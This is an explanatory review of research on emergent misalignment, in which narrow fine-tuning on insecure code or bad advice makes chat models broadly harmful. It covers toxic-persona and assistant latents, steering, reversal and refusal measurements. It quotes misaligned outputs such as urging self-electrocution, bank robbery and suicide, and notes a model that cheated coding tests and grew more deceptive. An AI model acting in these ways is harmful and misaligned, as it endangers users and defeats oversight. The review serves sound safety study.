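Fine-tuning a chat model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for eradicating humanity.

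Narrow training may loosen many rules at once because it strengthens a malicious character that the model had already learned from its training text. This explanation is better supported than the alternative, that narrow training damages a mechanism behind every kind of rule adherence. Such damage should also make models worse at following rules that have nothing to do with harm, but misaligned models follow format instructions about as well as they did before.

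### From bad advice to a bad character

Fine-tuning on incorrect answers in areas other than code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight such areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. They then asked the fine-tuned models 44 unrelated questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. All the incorrect datasets produced misalignment, and the matching correct ones did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

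Reinforcement learning had the same effect when the researchers rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information about how to misbehave than thousands of written answers. Wang and colleagues take this result as a sign that misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. The chains of thought fit that idea. The original o3-mini often mentioned that it was answering as ChatGPT, while the misaligned versions sometimes named other characters, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy" persona.

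The proposed explanation shares the persona selection model's premise that pretraining teaches a language model many characters. Training on bad car advice strengthens a malicious character, because strengthening it makes that advice more likely. The same character would also rob banks, so the model's answers get worse on other subjects too.

### The toxic persona latent

To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 questions and ranked the latents by how much their average activation increased after fine-tuning. They steered with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

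The strongest latent was #10, called the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it activates most on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as wartime airmen joking about the mansions they had shot at. In chats, it activates on jailbreaks, especially those that ask the model to adopt a persona. Adding the latent to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. In the experiments on advice and code, the increase in this latent's activation alone separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

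Even so, there does not seem to be a single evil character. Several of the other nine latents concern sarcasm, including one that fires on long passages of satirical bad advice. Steering with the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm latent did cause factual errors. Different training sets also activated different mixtures of latents. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations.

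The toxic persona latent can also become more active without visible misalignment. When 5% of the training answers were bad, the latent was already more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment began only once the share of bad answers reached a point somewhere between 25% and 75%. The latent was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tests, which scored zero on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive. A moderate increase in the latent's activity is therefore better treated as a warning than as proof that the model's character has changed.

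### How quickly the change reverses

A small amount of training undid the misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step. Afterward, 0.1% of its answers were still misaligned, and that figure came from a single ambiguous case. The same amount of training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, left 0.5% of answers misaligned.

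On a wider range of tests, the repair made all the bad behaviours less common, but some had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. The broad misalignment is therefore partly separable from the habit of writing insecure code, since it can largely disappear while more of the habit remains.

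Training can also spread good behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training. We would expect this if training can strengthen a good character in the same way, but these behavioural results do not identify the mechanism.

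### Losing the assistant

A malicious character may become stronger partly because the default one becomes weaker. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a December 2025 follow-up, examined the latents whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. The latent with the largest drop, #-1, fires on explanatory and instructional web text. In chats, it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Adding it back reduced misaligned answers to below 1% in every misaligned model, and fewer than 1% of answers were incoherent.

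For many of the assistant latents, subtracting the latent from the original GPT-4o produced little misalignment, even though restoring it repaired misaligned models. OpenAI therefore describes the misaligned-persona latents as actively driving misalignment and the assistant latents as protecting against it. When latent #-1 was subtracted, a language model described the answers as "creative, abstract, and whimsical", which resembles the theatrical style that Lu and colleagues saw when they steered models far from the assistant. A model that leaves its default character apparently does not become harmful unless it takes on a harmful character instead.

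### The same pattern in four open models

These results concern one commercial model, but Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice about the same subject. Comparing the two copies filters out changes caused only by the subject matter.

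For each SAE latent i, they computed

Δ_i = (average activation in the misaligned copy) − (average activation in the aligned copy)

over the same 44 questions that Wang and colleagues used. Most of the latents that changed had no obvious connection to alignment, and many only tracked particular tokens or the structure of the prompt. Among the others, latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active. Latents for refusal, crisis response, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant became less active.

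The researchers selected 25 to 39 promising latents per model and steered the aligned copies with them. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers on eight open-ended questions. The steering results exclude any run in which more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

| Model | After fine-tuning on bad advice | Best single latent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.9 to 27.1 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7 to 26.7 | 16.3 |
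| Gemma 2 9B | 16.7 to 27.5 | 35.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.4 to 35.0 | 62.1 |

The latent behind the 62.1% figure activates on attempts to put the model into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode, much like GPT-4o's toxic persona latent. About a fifth of the selected latents produced misalignment. Random latents from the same lists almost never did in the three models with reported results, so a latent can change a lot during fine-tuning without causing misalignment.

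A latent that can cause misalignment is not necessarily the one responsible for it in a fine-tuned model. In Gemma 2 9B, steering toward a latent for moralising about gender roles produced misaligned answers 35.0% of the time. But steering against it in the version fine-tuned on bad legal advice lowered the misalignment rate only from 16.7% to 14.6%. Steering against a latent for megalomaniacal declarations lowered the rate below 1% in all three fine-tuned versions. The same complication applies to refusal directions.

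Restoring suppressed latents also reduced misalignment. Strengthening a latent for claims about being an assistant lowered the rate in the medical version of Llama from 22.9% to 1.7%, and strengthening one for polite uncertainty lowered it in Gemma 2 from 27.5% to 1.3%. The second latent probably helps by bringing back the assistant's usual manner, since politeness is not a safety rule.

### Which texts activate these latents?

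If the characters come from pretraining, some pretraining text should resemble them. Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated 23 of the latents that cause misalignment. The highest-ranked documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. Many came from blogs and fan sites.

This shows which texts activate the latents, but not which texts created them. The developers have not published the models' training data, so the researchers used an open collection of web text as a stand-in. Removing such documents before pretraining would test this directly, but the researchers did not have the computing power.

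The researchers tested whether fine-tuning on the documents causes misalignment, and the result was mostly negative. They wrote a suitable user prompt for each document, cleaned up the document's text while keeping its content and tone, and trained the models to respond to the prompt with that text. At most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and 32.1% of answers in that run were incoherent. They also had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the documents. After training on these, misalignment reached 10.4% in Gemma 3 27B, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. Training with the same settings on questions and answers based on random documents produced 4.0% misalignment.

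Both the dark content and the form in which the model learns it matter. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant's role, and that synthetic answers do this efficiently. The cleaned-up documents also had a question-and-answer format, so that format alone cannot explain the efficiency. Perhaps the model treats the character as its own only when the answers sound like something the assistant would write.

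### Do separate fine-tunes change the same thing?

If different kinds of bad advice strengthen the same character, they should change the model in similar ways. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Soligo and colleagues computed a direction from the difference in mean activations between a model's misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and ablating it made many misaligned models more aligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that ablating a direction of this kind at every layer reduced one model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%.

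Fine-tuning does not seem to write the misalignment direction into the residual stream directly. The researchers trained only an adapter, a small addition to the model's weights, and its output had a cosine similarity of just 0.04 with that direction. Removing the direction from the adapter's output lowered misalignment only from 17% to 13%. The adapter must therefore write mostly something else, which later layers turn into the misalignment direction. Comparing what two adapters write could miss a mechanism they share in later layers.

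This is good evidence that misalignment from different datasets converges, but the similarity could partly reflect the starting point that all the fine-tuned models shared. The representation of misalignment could also be more complex than a single effective direction suggests, as the original researchers acknowledge.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) identifies three attention heads that matter in all three of the separate Qwen2.5-3B fine-tunes it compares. On fixed texts, the heads' activations in one model could partly replace those in another. This suggests that the heads have similar functions in each model, though partial replacement on fixed texts is weaker evidence than a change in what the models write.

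### Why doesn't the model learn only the narrow habit?

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice without changing its other behavior. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such a narrow solution on one narrow dataset by varying the learning schedule. No strong run stayed better aligned in general while fitting the training data equally well. Broad misalignment may therefore be easier to reach than a narrow solution, although a search over learning schedules could miss a narrow solution that exists.

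*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) seems to conflict with that result. It reports that models master the narrow task before they become misaligned, and that stopping training early usually avoids misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance. The two results can both be true if training first teaches the model most of the task in a narrow way, then strengthens a bad character to fit the rest of the data. Neither experiment tests that sequence directly.

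Another possible explanation doesn't require a character. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. When training and test prompts had overlapping activations, fine-tuning also tended to shift them in similar ways. Misalignment could therefore spread to whatever the model already represents as similar to the training prompts. This is compatible with the persona account, since questions that call for advice may resemble each other partly because the same character answers them.

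Susceptibility varies widely between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* finds consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and a strong relationship with model size. Vetter and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in all four models they tested, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. The studies used different data and training, so a claim about which models are vulnerable needs to specify both.

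### Harmful answers without fewer refusals

Two comparisons suggest that misaligned models do not give harmful answers simply because they have stopped refusing. Betley and colleagues found that their models behaved differently from models trained to comply with harmful requests. Wang and colleagues studied a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which had no training to refuse. This alone did not make it broadly misaligned. It scored 7% on their misalignment test, and its bad answers were concentrated in a few narrow areas, such as recommending suicide to vulnerable users. Fine-tuning on bad advice then made it about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version became after the same fine-tuning, even though it had no refusal training to undo.

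The 7% still matters because about half of those answers recommended suicide in response to ordinary questions about life problems. Training a model to answer everything evidently did more than stop it from refusing.

Domingues and colleagues measured both harmful answers and refusals. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 prompts, leaving out any prompt on the same subject as the training data. The table gives average changes in percentage points. The refusal column covers all the prompts, including many that a model would not normally refuse.

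| Model | Harmful answers to dangerous requests | Abusive answers | Refusals overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | +58.1 | +63.3 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +25.7 | +30.9 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.2 | +17.6 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +9.6 | +16.1 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.3 | +18.9 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +7.8 | +17.3 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +3.1 | +4.3 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

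Each behaviour accounts for about an eighth of the prompts. If every new harmful or abusive answer from Ministral had replaced a refusal, its overall refusal rate would have fallen by about 15 points, but it fell by only 6.3. So many of the new answers probably replaced safe answers that were not refusals, unless the model also began to refuse more on other prompts. In the two Gemma 3 models, refusals and harmful answers both became more common.

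This matches Lu and colleagues' finding that steering toward the assistant character mostly made answers harmless without turning them into refusals. A character can affect what a model says without changing how often it refuses. Vetter and colleagues' finding that refusal latents were suppressed does not contradict this, because latents can accompany refusals without controlling them.

### When the training data are harmless

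Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal without any bad examples. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Qi and colleagues weakened refusal with a few harmless demonstrations of a persona that always accepts instructions. Ordinary instruction data could have the same effect. A change of character could explain the effect of the persona demonstrations, since they teach the model to be unconditionally obedient, but it is a less obvious explanation for the effect of ordinary data.

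Domingues and colleagues did not see this effect in most of their controls, which were models trained on nearly the same prompts but with good answers. On average, these models did not give more harmful answers to dangerous requests. The exception was Ministral trained on secure code, which became noticeably more misaligned. Harmless fine-tuning therefore weakens safety under some conditions, and the amount of training may matter.

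Narrow training may loosen many rules because safety has no distinct subspace in the weights, as research from 2025 indicates. Training for another purpose could then change weights that safety depends on. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites evidence from Arturi and colleagues (2025) that narrow fine-tunes on different tasks change overlapping parts of the weights. This overlap would let unrelated training disturb refusal even if that training and refusal shared no rule-following mechanism.

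General disruption from fine-tuning can also look like misalignment, even when the model hasn't taken on a malicious character. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written data, some answers became incoherent and misaligned after 5 to 10 steps. Good and bad data had similar effects, and the toxic persona latent was not very active.

### Are format rules affected?

Domingues and colleagues also tested the models on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark. If misalignment came from damage to a general rule-following mechanism, scores should have dropped. Averaged over the eight models, the change in score ranged from −3.6 to +1.8 points across the 13 training datasets, with a mean of only −0.1. Most of the datasets lowered scores on a mathematics benchmark, so the training was strong enough to affect other abilities.

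This is the best evidence here against a single mechanism for all rules. But the researchers used only 200 IFEval problems, and an average over models could hide a decline in one model. As in Fafuła's stock experiment, nothing opposed the format rules, so the test might have missed a weakened tendency to obey.

Another of their results is better evidence that models differ in how susceptible they are to fine-tuning than that harmful behaviours share a single mechanism. One component explained 77.5% of the variation across the eight bad behaviours, but the researchers had first subtracted each dataset's average, so most of the remaining variation was between models. Ministral changed a great deal on nearly every behaviour, and Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed on any. A model that is more affected by fine-tuning would score higher on all eight behaviours even if each had a separate mechanism.

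Deception was the least tied to the rest, apart from giving information relevant to weapons of mass destruction. A steering experiment also suggests that honesty is partly separate. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered an honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering with an honesty vector from the original model raised the honesty score to at least 74.6%, well above its level before the training, but 20.8% to 24.2% of answers were still misaligned, depending on the steering method. If honesty and harmlessness depended on the same mechanism, raising honesty above its original level should have reduced misaligned answers further.

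There is much less evidence about assigned personas and system prompts. The increase in role-play latents that Vetter and colleagues found could mean that misaligned models take on characters more readily, or only that they have taken on a bad one. The deception test is also ambiguous. Its system prompt sets up a scenario in which the model is under pressure to deny a fact, so a model that lies more may be following the scenario more closely. Giving misaligned models a harmless role to play, or a format rule that the user contradicts, would show whether they ignore the system prompt in general or only the restraints on harm.
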